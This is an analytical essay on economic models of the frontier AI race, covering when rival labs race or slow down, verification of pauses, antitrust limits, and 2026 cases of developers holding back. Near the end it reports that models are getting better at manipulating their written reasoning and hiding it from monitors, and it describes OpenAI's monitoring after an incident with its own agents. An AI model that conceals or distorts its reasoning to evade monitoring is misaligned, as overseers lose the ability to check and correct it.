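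A lab loses much less by taking a less drastic step. If it cuts its research share from 50% to 5%, the risk falls to 65%, and the lab's expected payoff drops by only about 4%, while each rival gains nearly 60%. Racing is still the lab's best selfish choice, but by such a small margin that something the model omits could change the answer. For example, the model leaves out revenue from customers, and the lab would have twice as much computing power to serve them. But the lab would also finish more than a year after its rivals, and customers might not wait.

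Whether rivals respond to restraint by slowing down or speeding up depends on how many there are. When one lab slows slightly, each of the others has a better chance of the prize and so more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But if a lab's chance was small to begin with, each month of head start now improves it by more, which is a reason to speed up. Rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the business each lab keeps whether or not it wins, where *N* is the number of labs. This is always true with two labs. With three, the prize must be worth more than 3 times as much as that business, and with four, more than 8 times.

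Gan's baseline is exactly on the boundary, so rivals don't immediately respond to a small act of restraint, but they slow down in response to a large one. UChicago Harris describes a more hopeful result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues: when one firm credibly commits to slowing down, its rivals slow down too, and all the firms can end up better off. Both models suggest that restraint has to be credible, and in Gan's, it may work better between two leaders than among four.

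### Publishing everything

Gan finds one way to remove the incentive to race without limiting anyone's speed. If every lab immediately publishes each discovery about building more capable AI, all labs always have the same capabilities and none can get ahead. A lab that does more research then makes every lab arrive sooner and adds to the danger from the technology they share. With no advantage over rivals to gain, it weighs that danger only against the benefit of getting its payoff sooner. Its hurdle falls to 0.25%, and the labs slow to the pace of the common rule.

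The AI Futures Project uses a similar idea in a narrower proposal. Companies would have to spend a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps 25%, on safety research and publish nearly all the code and results. A company that secretly used this computing power to improve its models' capabilities would pay for all of it but share the benefit with every competitor. Regulators would no longer have to decide which research counts as safety, which is often unclear. But companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments for fear of leaking it, which would make the experiments less useful.

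Real releases fall far short of Gan's ideal. A delay in publishing gives the lab a head start, and with the fitted *κ*, a four-month head start improves its odds against each rival by about 35%. Labs also keep much of their research private, and a lab that publishes some discoveries but withholds the most valuable ones can still get ahead. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz quotes Peter Wildeford's observation that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than their public ones.

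Gan leaves out that published discoveries would also reach foreign rivals. They would help companies too far behind to compete, and any newcomer that kept its own improvements secret could build on everyone else's work and pull ahead.

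## When rivals can slow down together without enforcement

Labs in Gan's model choose their research share once, so they can't react to one another. Real developers decide again with each AI system they build, and they watch their rivals. A developer that slows down can see whether the others follow and speed up again if they don't. This can make slowing down worthwhile even when nobody can enforce a promise to do so.

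In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each developer gets 6 if both hold back, 3 if both race, 8 if it races alone and 1 if it holds back alone. Suppose they choose again every few months, and each plans to hold back until the other races and to race from then on. A developer that breaks away gains 2 in the first round and loses 3 in every later round. Let *δ* be how much a developer values the next round compared with this one, allowing for impatience and the chance that the game ends. Holding back is at least as good as breaking away if 3*δ*/(1 − *δ*) is at least 2, which means *δ* is at least 0.4.

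A developer can also test at little risk whether its rival will slow down, by holding back for one round. If the rival keeps racing, the developer loses 2 and can return to racing. If the rival follows, the developer gains 3 in every round after that.

Restraint lasts only if each developer notices quickly enough when its rival starts racing. If noticing takes *k* rounds, the condition becomes *δ*^*k* ≥ 0.4. With *δ* = 0.8, restraint survives a delay of four rounds but not five. Restraint also requires that the developers not know which round is the last. If they both know, each will race in that round, so neither has anything to lose by racing in the round before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so both race from the start. A race that ends when somebody gains a permanent lead has this problem, although it is milder if nobody can tell when that will happen.

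In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, where firms choose only once, a firm must commit to a slower pace before its rivals will follow. When choices repeat, a developer may not need to make that commitment, because it can protect itself by speeding up again.

### When stopping is final

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that watch each other but can't restart once they have stopped, because rebuilding their teams and infrastructure would cost too much. Both firms advance at the same steady speed until they stop. The hazard depends only on the more advanced firm and disappears when both have stopped. A firm that has stopped keeps earning profits from the technology it already has, but earns less if its rival continues.

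A firm whose rival is not advancing only has to compare the percentage rate at which further progress raises its profits with the hazard, which is the yearly risk of a disaster that would destroy all of those profits. If progress raises profits by 20% a year, the firm should continue if the hazard is 10% a year and stop if it is 30%.

Fudenberg and Koh use this rule to find the most and the least that two rivals will develop the technology. The upper bound is the point at which a firm that is level with its rival would stop if it believed the rival would develop no further. That belief is too optimistic, because a rival that keeps going will take some of the profits. Since even a firm that believed this would stop at the upper bound, neither firm has a good reason to go past it.

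The argument for the upper bound works backwards from the last firm to stop. Suppose both firms have reached that point and A stops. B sees this at once and, now facing a rival that is standing still, stops too. A can predict this, so it knows that stopping won't leave it behind, and it stops. The same reasoning works for more than two firms. The last one still developing would stop on its own, the one before it knows that the last will follow, and so on back to the first.

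The lower bound is the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. In this model, a more advanced rival never weakens a firm's incentive to improve its own technology, so the last firm to stop reaches at least the lower bound, however far its rival has advanced.

One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples shows how far apart these bounds can be. If we read its numbers as yearly rates, a firm that is level with its rival can raise its profits by 80% a year, with 30 points from a better product and 50 from taking the rival's customers. The hazard starts at 20% a year and grows by about half each year.

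| | Development stops after | Hazard at that point | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best common stopping date for the two firms | 1.0 years | 30% a year | 22% |
| Lower bound | 1.9 years | 43% a year | 44% |
| Upper bound | 3.5 years | 80% a year | 78% |

The first row shows what the firms would choose if they could bind themselves to a common date. They would ignore the 50 points from taking each other's customers, because those gains cancel out, and stop when the hazard reached 30%. Without a binding agreement, both firms continue to the upper bound in the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh calculate for this case. They stop there without enforcement, but they have probably had a disaster by then.

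The result also assumes that stopping ends the danger. In the July version of the paper, Fudenberg and Koh consider a hazard that persists after everyone has stopped, which could happen if dangerous models stayed in use. A firm then can't escape the existing danger by stopping, so it considers only how much danger it would add by continuing. It should stop when the proportional gain in profits falls below the yearly rise in the hazard divided by the sum of the hazard and the discount rate.

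Suppose the discount rate is 5% a year and the hazard rises by 4 percentage points a year. If the hazard is now 5%, a firm should stop once progress adds less than 40% a year to its profits, but if the hazard is 35%, it should stop only once progress adds less than 10%. A developer that thinks existing models have already put it in great danger therefore has less reason to stop than one that still feels safe, which Fudenberg and Koh call a "nothing left to lose" effect.

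### When rivals find out late

Stopping is riskier for a firm if its rival learns of it only after a delay, because until then the rival keeps taking the firm's customers and the hazard continues. If the delay is long enough, stopping first is a mistake and racing forever becomes an equilibrium, even though both firms would stop if each could immediately see what the other was doing.

In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm's progress raises its own profits by 50% a year and lowers its rival's by 25%. The discount rate is 10% a year, and a disaster would come after an average of one year of racing. If both firms stop at once, each gets a payoff worth 10 years of its current profits. If both race forever, each gets 1.2 years' worth. If one firm stops and its rival never does, the firm that stops gets 0.7 years' worth.

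In this case, racing forever can sustain itself only if the average delay is more than 15 years. Stopping together is worth so much more than racing that a firm gains by stopping first even if its rivals respond slowly. The limit is lower if the danger is smaller or the firms are less patient. It is 7 years with a hazard of 60% a year, and 3 years with the original hazard and a discount rate of 50%. These are still long delays for an industry in which a new model can lose its lead in eight days, so late detection alone is a weak explanation for a race this dangerous.

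A short delay in detection still does some harm, because each firm would rather stop second. By waiting, a firm gains a little technology and avoids being left behind, so both go past the point where they would have stopped if they could see each other's actions immediately. Fudenberg and Koh show that, once detection is fast enough, the average overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

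### Doubts about whether a rival will ever stop

Delay is more damaging when a firm also suspects that its rival will never stop, whatever it sees. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival "crazy", but a sensible company that believed the danger was imaginary would behave the same way.

With the numbers above and an average delay of two years, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational. If that probability is below about 9%, no firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Between 9% and 17%, there are two equilibria: rational firms all stop at the same moment, or they all race forever because none will stop first. Above 17%, stopping first is worth the risk if the rival would otherwise keep racing. Two rational firms may still fail to stop, but when the probability is 50%, the chance of that is at most about 4%.

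These thresholds are low because the hazard in the example is so high, at 100% a year. If it is 60% a year, the firms race in every equilibrium unless each believes there is at least a 38% chance that the other is rational.

Faster detection can at first make it harder for rivals to stop together. Suppose two firms plan to stop on the same day. Either one could continue in secret until it had proof that the other had stopped, and then stop as well. If the rival is rational and stops as planned, a firm that stops on time gets a payoff of 10. A firm that waits for proof gets 5.5 if proof takes two years on average, and 6.9 if it takes one. The faster proof arrives, the less a firm loses by waiting for it, so more firms wait and the plan collapses.

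If each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that the other is rational, they can stop together when the average delay is longer than about 2.3 years, but not when it is between seven months and 2.3 years. When the delay is under seven months, stopping first is worthwhile because a rational rival will respond soon enough.

This is a good reason not to assume that a little more openness must help, but the problem arises only when trust falls in a narrow range, about 7% to 12% in this example and roughly 34% to 42% at a hazard of 60%. When trust is above that range, faster detection never makes the firms unable to stop together.

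### When developers can pause and resume

A developer that pauses for six months can usually start again, so stopping is rarely final. The July version of *Racing to Ruin* warns that its upper bound fails when developers can resume, because threats to do so could lead to either a longer race or an earlier stop. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) addresses this problem with a new model.

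Two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from zero to a maximum of 1. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* that is slower than the maximum. Both firms face a hazard only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold. If that firm pauses, the hazard continues until the threshold catches up.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. A racing firm always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, firms that are level race up to the safety threshold and then advance along it at speed *g*. If they are already above the threshold, they pause until it catches up, unless it is too far behind. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, while the leader chooses whatever gives it the highest payoff. The leader may wait for its rival immediately, race for a while first, or never wait.

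Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. When both race, each firm's profits grow at *α* − *β*. When both pace, they grow at *g*(*α* − *β*), but the hazard is zero. Racing therefore adds (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) to each firm's profit growth but brings the hazard. If the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold, level firms prefer joint pacing when the hazard exceeds that gain.

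For example, suppose that safety advances at half the maximum speed and profits grow by 10% a year when both firms race. Joint pacing gives them 5% growth, so they prefer pacing to racing when the hazard is above 5% a year. With a discount rate of 12%, pacing is worth 14.3 years of current profits. Racing is worth 25 years of current profits if the hazard is 2% a year and 8.3 if it is 10%.

If safety research speeds up, firms give up less growth by waiting for it, so the cutoff falls. With *g* = 0.8, it is 2% a year. In Gan's model, better safety methods made labs go faster, which cancelled part of the benefit. Pacing firms also go faster when *g* rises, but they never get ahead of the threshold, so they keep all of the benefit.

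That both firms prefer joint pacing doesn't mean that each prefers to pace. Suppose that *α* is 30% and *β* is 20%. A firm that races while its rival keeps pacing gains 15 points of growth a year, not 5, because its rival is no longer taking its customers at full speed. With a hazard of 10%, these are the payoffs if each firm chooses one pace for ever, in years of current profits:

| | B paces | B races |
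|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 14.3, 14.3 | 3.7, 50 |
| **A races** | 50, 3.7 | 8.3, 8.3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and if the firms could not react to each other, both would race. But each firm's ability to respond turns it into a trust game. A can't expect B to keep pacing once B sees A race ahead. If B responds at once, A gets about 8.3 by breaking away instead of the 14.3 it would get if B kept pacing, so A keeps pacing.

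The outcome then depends on the hazard. Below 5% a year, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not, because either firm would do better in an open race. Between 5% and 15%, both are equilibria. Above 15%, which is the value of (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium but constant racing is not, because a firm in front would rather slow down for a while at the safety threshold, even if its rival never slowed.

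In the middle range, a firm can't bring about pacing just by slowing down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, if the leader slowed until its rival caught up, the rival would keep racing and the leader would have to resume. The leader would end up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. That is a small loss to accept for finding out what the rival will do, but the leader in the example already knows, so it doesn't slow down.

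How far safety is behind also matters. With a hazard of 10% a year and the other numbers above, two level firms already past the threshold would pause for up to 4.3 years while safety caught up. If safety needed longer, they would race, because waiting means giving up growth while still being exposed to the danger. That limit allows the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could make a big difference, but not the many years that Lifland thinks are needed. If Lifland is right, two selfish firms with these payoffs might race rather than wait.

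Cooperation between the firms isn't always safe either. With a 10% hazard, the example also has an equilibrium in which one firm races while the other waits, and then they switch. Each does better this way than by pacing, because a firm's profits rise quickly when it advances alone, and each is willing to wait because its turn will come. But the more advanced firm moves ahead of the safety threshold, so everyone else bears a risk that joint pacing would have avoided.

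### Hidden models

Developers usually see a rival's best model only when it goes on sale, as OpenAI's quick response to Anthropic in November 2026 showed. A developer could therefore say it was slowing down and keep releasing modest models while building a much better one in private.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* accounts for secret racing by assuming that a new model stays hidden for a fixed time before its developer releases it. If developer A races secretly, developer B keeps to the slower pace until it sees the first model A built while racing. Both then go at full speed, so B can never close the lead A has built up. A earns higher profits from that lead until a disaster happens.

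With *g* = 0.5, *α* = 30%, *β* = 20% and a discount rate of 12%, joint pacing is worth 14.3 and survives these delays:

| Hazard per year | Value of racing together | Longest hidden period that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 16.7 | None |
| 5.5% | 13.3 | 8.5 months |
| 6% | 12.5 | 17 months |
| 8% | 10 | 4.3 years |
| 10% | 8.3 | 7.7 years |
| 15% or more | 5.9 or less | Any |

If racing is clearly worse than slowing down together, a developer can tolerate a lot of secrecy, because the race that follows a breakaway is a heavy punishment. A firm that finds the two nearly equal may be tempted to break away if it can hide doing so for just a few months. Above 15%, a firm has no reason to race ahead even if its rival never finds out.

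These limits would be much shorter in a fast race. If every rate in the example, including the discount rate, were ten times as high, the 4.3 years would become about five months. These higher rates might better describe a period when AI was doing most AI research, and developers do keep models to themselves for months.

The model also assumes that a hidden system earns nothing and endangers nobody until its release. In reality, a hidden system can help its developer build the next one, which makes secret racing more tempting. But it could also cause a disaster inside the company, and a developer that took this risk seriously would have less to gain from secrecy. It isn't clear which effect is stronger.

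### What the models leave out

Both models make cooperation look easier than it is because they have only two firms, whereas AI has at least four leading developers. The backward reasoning in *Racing to Ruin* extends to more firms if each firm can see the others and knows they are rational. But each added rival might be one that never stops. If a developer is 80% sure that each of three rivals would eventually stop, and its doubts about them are independent, it should be only 51% sure that all three would. In Gan's model, restraint by one lab also has less effect on the others when there are more labs.

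Neither model allows new developers to enter the race. In practice, restraint is also harder because a newcomer could use a joint slowdown to catch up, and companies that give away their AI models could take customers from the firms that were waiting. Incumbents could wait for one newcomer to catch up and then hold back together with it, but they can't keep doing this for many newcomers in succession.

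In the example, the firms also know the hazard and agree about it. If A thinks it is 10% a year and B thinks it is 2%, B expects to do better by racing, and A's willingness to pace won't help. The most optimistic developer can therefore lead all of them to race. The true hazard may also be too low to support pacing. A 10% chance of disaster spread evenly over a decade is about 1% a year, well below the example's 5% cutoff. Firms gain less from cooperating when the hazard is lower, as in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

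By contrast, the assumption that firms care only about profit makes slowing down look harder. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a disaster costs a firm only its future profits. The people who run AI companies would also lose their lives in the worst disasters, and Fudenberg and Koh note that counting any wider losses makes pacing easier to sustain. If the danger is about 1% a year, an executive who cared only about profits would race, but one who also wanted to stay alive might well not. Some executives, however, also want the fame or power of arriving first, which would make them keener to race than the firms in the model.

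The effect of assuming a fixed safety threshold is harder to judge. Every firm in the model knows exactly where the threshold is, so it can safely advance right up to it. Real developers would have to guess. A cautious developer would leave a margin and give up some growth, while an optimistic rival might pass the threshold without realizing it. On the other hand, real developers can speed up safety research, which the firms in the model can't, so they would lose less by pacing themselves.

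### What verification would have to reveal

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, June 2026) examines Anthropic's statement that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This is the strategy of a player in a trust game. Anthropic's conditions were that several well-resourced labs, in more than one country, would stop on the same terms and that each could check that the others had stopped. The labs would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

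A check can help rivals slow down together only if it shows how capable each developer's best internal model is and how fast it is improving, since released models show only what the developer could do some time ago. Rivals also need this information before a secret lead becomes worth having. An outside evaluator working inside the company could get it to them sooner.

To check that developers have slowed down, an inspector would need to see how much computing power goes into research and how much of that research AI systems do. Counting large training runs would not be enough, because researchers can keep improving their methods while a run is postponed. A complete pause would be easier to check than a speed limit, because any serious capability work would break it, whereas a speed limit requires a measure of progress that all the developers accept.

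Checks can show what a rival is doing now but not what it will do next, and a developer might slow down only until it saw a good moment to race ahead. The best evidence that a developer won't do this is probably a record of slowing down when that was against its own interests. A paused developer must also keep its researchers and computers ready to resume, because otherwise it couldn't carry out its threat to race. Its rivals may find it hard to tell these preparations from cheating.

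Developers that slow down without a formal agreement face less antitrust risk in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade, and Felstead explains that a developer that decides on its own to pause has made no agreement. A formal pact to stop developing products could count as an agreement to limit output, which courts usually condemn without considering the reasons for it. The Supreme Court has rejected engineers' defense of a ban on competitive bidding on the grounds that price competition would endanger the public.

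But developers make a joint pause trustworthy by notifying each other, submitting to checks and facing consequences for breaking away, and a court could use all of this against them as evidence of an agreement. Felstead thinks it would be easier to defend an arrangement in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products. A law requiring developers to stop at certain levels of capability would largely remove the problem, but then the government would be enforcing the slowdown.

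## What developers' own conduct shows

One argument that racing pays relies on developers' conduct rather than game theory. AI developers know their costs, customers and rivals better than any economist does, they have billions of dollars at stake, and they race. If holding back paid better, surely at least one of them would have noticed by now.

This argument works well for ordinary business decisions. A company that charges too much loses sales within weeks, and one that never learns goes bankrupt, so there is usually a good reason for what successful companies do. But companies get no such feedback about a rare disaster until it happens. If haste carries a 5% risk of catastrophe every year, the industry still has a 77% chance of avoiding one for five years, and during those years the hasty developers will seem to have better judgment than the careful ones.

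Even if developers have judged their interests correctly, the fact that they race doesn't show whether they are in a trust game or a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is the best response to a rival that races in both games, so two developers in a trust game can both race even though each would stop if the other did. To tell the games apart, we would need to watch a developer that was sure its rivals were holding back, since it would keep racing only in a prisoner's dilemma. No leading developer seems to have been in that position.

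In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), comes close to describing such a best reply. He writes that OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves itself because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He adds that this doesn't mean he thinks greatly speeding up AI research is the right thing for researchers to do collectively. So he thinks racing benefits OpenAI as things stand, but we can't infer from this what OpenAI would do if Anthropic and Google stopped.

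### Optimists, owners and staff

Developers may also race because they think the danger is small. Suppose that the true risk is 15%, that racing is worthwhile only below 10%, and that equally capable people form honest estimates anywhere between 5% and 25%. If only those with estimates below 10% start AI companies, the people in charge will have underestimated the risk, even though they are as capable and honest as those who stayed out.

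This explanation doesn't fit everybody, since Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* quotes Jacob Coxon's claim that executives he has met "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He says they admit their fear in private but choose sensible-sounding words for the press. Nobody can check his account of private conversations, but he had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

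People who believe in the danger may still gain from rushing, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a rushed release has a 90% chance of earning a company 20 and a 10% chance of doing 1,000 worth of harm. Counting everyone's losses, the average result is −82. But if the company is worth 100, its owners can lose at most 100, so on average they gain 18 and lose 10. Owners of a company worth 300 would lose 30 on average, more than the 18 they gain, and should refuse. The gap between total harm and the owners' financial loss is extreme in a shared disaster, because human extinction would cost the owners no more money than bankruptcy.

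Employees who hold share options may want to gamble even when shareholders shouldn't. An option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price, say today's price of 100. If a risky project is equally likely to raise the share price by 50 or cut it by 80, shareholders lose 15 per share on average. The employee gains 25 per option on average, because the option is worth 50 if the price rises and nothing if it falls.

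A large investor, such as a pension fund, that owns shares in several AI companies gains little when one takes customers from another, and a disaster at any of them would hurt it. That should make it more interested in a joint slowdown than any single company is. But Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on optimism about AI, so the fund could lose a great deal if a slowdown made investors doubt the whole industry.

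Some motives have little to do with money. Grace mentions the pleasure of working out how minds operate well enough to build new ones, which many researchers would find hard to give up. Pachocki explains that OpenAI sought far more computing power than it first planned partly because it wanted to influence the effects of AGI. A founder who cares enough about that influence may race even when waiting would be better for shareholders.

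The July statement by more than 1,200 employees showed that not everyone inside these companies wants to hurry. Outsiders see the choice of whoever has the most say, which may be good for that person and bad for the company, or the reverse.

### Living to see the benefits

Some people want powerful AI soon because they hope it will save their lives. Grace describes the fear of dying "on the cusp of a utopian eternity". A short delay could mean such a death for people alive now, though it would hardly matter to later generations. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Amodei himself survived an early-stage cancer that nobody could have treated fifty years ago.

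Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates how much risk this hope could justify. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would raise that to about 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If launching it immediately has a probability *x* of killing everyone, launching still raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%.

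The result depends heavily on how much superintelligence would extend people's lives. If it added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%. Even with 1,400 years at stake, waiting may be better than launching now, because safety research could reduce the risk in the meantime.

Suppose the risk starts at 20% and halves every year. In the simplest version of Bostrom's timing model, someone who expects to live another 40 years should want the launch in about two and a half years, when the risk is down to 3%. Someone with only ten years left should want it in about eight months, at a risk of nearly 13%. Bostrom likewise concludes that old and sick people should prefer an earlier launch than young and healthy people. In most of the cases he tries, the best delay is less than ten years.

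Most people are more cautious than these averages imply. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, and Bostrom finds that allowing for this caution lengthens the best delays. He also counts only people already alive, leaving the interests of future generations for later work. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom finds the paper's case for speed abhorrent under present circumstances. At 58, he has more to gain from quick medical progress than most people, but he worries that the race will kill him before he turns 65.

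The hope of a longer life can explain why a developer hurries, but it gives little reason to race, because a rival's medicine would work just as well. Someone who only wants a longer life gains little by joining rivals that are already going as fast as they can, and has more reason to hurry if they stop. In a trust game, by contrast, each side is more willing to stop if it expects the others to. An executive with this motive might keep going after everyone else had agreed to pause, so rivals' promises to stop would not solve the problem.

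In many of his scenarios, Bostrom favours moving quickly until AGI is ready and then pausing briefly before deploying it, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He expects safety research to progress fastest just after researchers have the finished system to study, so he thinks a pause of months or a few years at that point is often worth more than the same delay earlier. Before the pause, a developer following this strategy would look very much like one that was racing.

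### Races against rivals that weren't racing

Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July statement, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. According to Axios, he warned that governments afraid of falling behind might tolerate catastrophic risks. The comparison is also useful because the rival the project's scientists feared most had largely dropped out of the race to build a bomb.

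German chemists discovered in 1938 that uranium atoms could split. Physicists who had fled the Nazis realized that Germany might use the discovery to build a bomb, and in 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt. But in 1942 the German authorities decided they couldn't build a bomb in time to affect the war, and their scientists went on with small reactor experiments. Allied investigators learned how little Germany had achieved when they captured documents in Strasbourg in November 1944. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards because he felt it had lost its purpose. Nearly all of his colleagues stayed, and tested the bomb two months after Germany surrendered.

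The missile gap of the late 1950s was an American overestimate of the Soviet arsenal. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence officials thought it could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 election campaign. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped intelligence officials cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was about four.

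Correcting the mistake did not end the build-up. The United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union, now really behind, built enough missiles to overtake it by the early 1970s. A race that begins with a false belief can therefore create the rival people had imagined.

Neither example shows that the Americans were foolish. Given what they knew in 1942, they may have been right to start the project if there was even a modest chance that Hitler would get the bomb. But their decision is evidence of what people believed about Germany, and a historian who inferred from it that Germany was racing would be wrong.

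AI companies are unlikely to be wrong about having rivals, since Anthropic and OpenAI released competing models eight days apart in November 2026. They could more easily be wrong about what a rival is building in private, how much they would lose by coming second, or how dangerous their own systems are. The historical parallel fits the United States and China better, because Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. Developers' boasts deserve the same suspicion as Khrushchev's. A developer that exaggerates its progress to impress investors may also convince its rivals that they have to hurry.

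### When developers have held back

If racing were the dominant strategy for every developer, holding back would always be a mistake, and developers would rarely give up much to do it. Grace thinks that people give in to economic pressure less often than they suppose. She cites American regulators' ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year. Hardly anyone has pursued human cloning either, even without an agreement between countries. But no company expected a strep vaccine to give it a permanent lead over every competitor, so developers' own decisions are better evidence about AI.

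Anthropic had trained the first version of its model Claude by the summer of 2022. It kept the model for safety research instead of releasing it, partly because it didn't want to speed up the competition. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and it reached about 100 million users within two months. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, at least six months after it could have.

This may be the most expensive case of restraint so far, if Claude could have matched ChatGPT's success. But Anthropic was then a small company that might not have coped with 100 million users, so the cost could be far lower. Even so, Anthropic later passed OpenAI in sales to businesses, by Menlo's estimate. The safety benefit looks small, because the rush Anthropic hoped to avoid began within months.

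In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos, that it was not releasing. The model could find and exploit security flaws in widely used software, some of which had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Anthropic gave up the sales that a general release would have brought, and introduced a newer Mythos model seven months later. Its business seems to have suffered little, if at all. Its revenue was above $11.5 billion in the quarter that began in April, according to *急踩刹车，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. OpenAI took in $6.7 billion in the same quarter.

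Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos from customers is weak evidence that it was willing to slow down. A developer can still use a withheld model for research, which may even widen its lead. Anthropic was also avoiding harm for which customers, courts and the government would have blamed it.

OpenAI's pause is more informative because it affected training. At the end of July 2026, Altman said that a security incident involving the company's own AI agents had forced it to temporarily stop training models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, also attributes the pause to early evidence that Astra, a model the company was about to release, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules.

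OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also isolated its research computers more strictly. It left many jobs paused until it could move them to safer systems, and these changes caused "significant costs and delays to frontier research." OpenAI began monitoring far more of what its models did with tools, and staff were supposed to stop the work if they couldn't rule out a serious alarm within 30 minutes. The monitoring added about 20% to the computing each monitored task needed.

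Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, adds that OpenAI moved resources into safety. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, Altman said that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime".

OpenAI slowed some of its work at a bad time for the company. Liu reports that its revenue had grown 18% from one quarter to the next, which disappointed investors who were watching Anthropic grow much faster, and that its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. A company in that position has strong reasons to cut corners, so the slowdown counts against the claim that a developer under pressure can never slow down.

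It is less clear how much OpenAI slowed down. Altman still expected to release new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones. GPT-6 Astra came out about two weeks after his announcement. If Lifland is right about how little time postponing a training run gains, a two-week pause on its own might delay dangerous capabilities by less than a day. The run that stayed on hold and the paused research jobs probably mattered more.

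OpenAI's research continued while its largest run was on hold in mid-August. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of experiments per researcher was then the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. AI agents were doing much of the troubleshooting that teams used to handle in office hours. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 6 September OpenAI put the agents' work at 3.1 days for every day that a human worked. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents between four and eight hours needed some human help. A company with this much automated research can pause its biggest project and still make rapid progress.

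OpenAI held back again at the end of September, suspending the release of a new model over internal safety concerns. Expansión's *Queremos asegurarnos de que sea seguro* (2026) discusses the decision alongside the company's promise to spend more on safety and alignment, made after the summer's incidents. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after the suspension.

These cases are few, and the companies chose to make them public. Developers have good reason to announce a pause that makes them look responsible, but not a skipped test. Some commenters Liu describes suspected that a safety pause was fashionable marketing, or a convenient excuse for a training run that was going badly. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a pause was made for safety or for one of these reasons. No one knows how OpenAI's sales or Anthropic's position would have developed if the companies had gone ahead.

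The cases show that developers can tolerate waiting a few weeks before resuming some of their training, or a few months before releasing a model. They are much weaker evidence about a slowdown that would leave a company half a year behind. Most of the cases also involved a danger that the developer would have been blamed for, such as a model that helped criminals or attacked another company. A selfish developer has good reason to prevent such harms even if it cares nothing about its rivals' safety.

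### The calls to slow down in September 2026

Pachocki published his essay three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. He writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, and says OpenAI will hold back on its own when necessary. He doesn't say how long such a slowdown would last or exactly what would trigger it.

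The essay gives a selfish reason for caution that the economic models mostly leave out. OpenAI checks a model mainly by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Pachocki reports that this is becoming less reliable, because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing that reasoning down. He expects AI progress to depend increasingly on confidence in monitoring. A developer can't safely leave research to agents it can't trust, so work on monitoring may help it go faster.

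Pachocki also says the best argument for speed is that the world needs powerful AI to defend itself against other AI. He takes this argument seriously but thinks it must not become an excuse for recklessness. A company that sells defensive AI would have a commercial reason to find it convincing.

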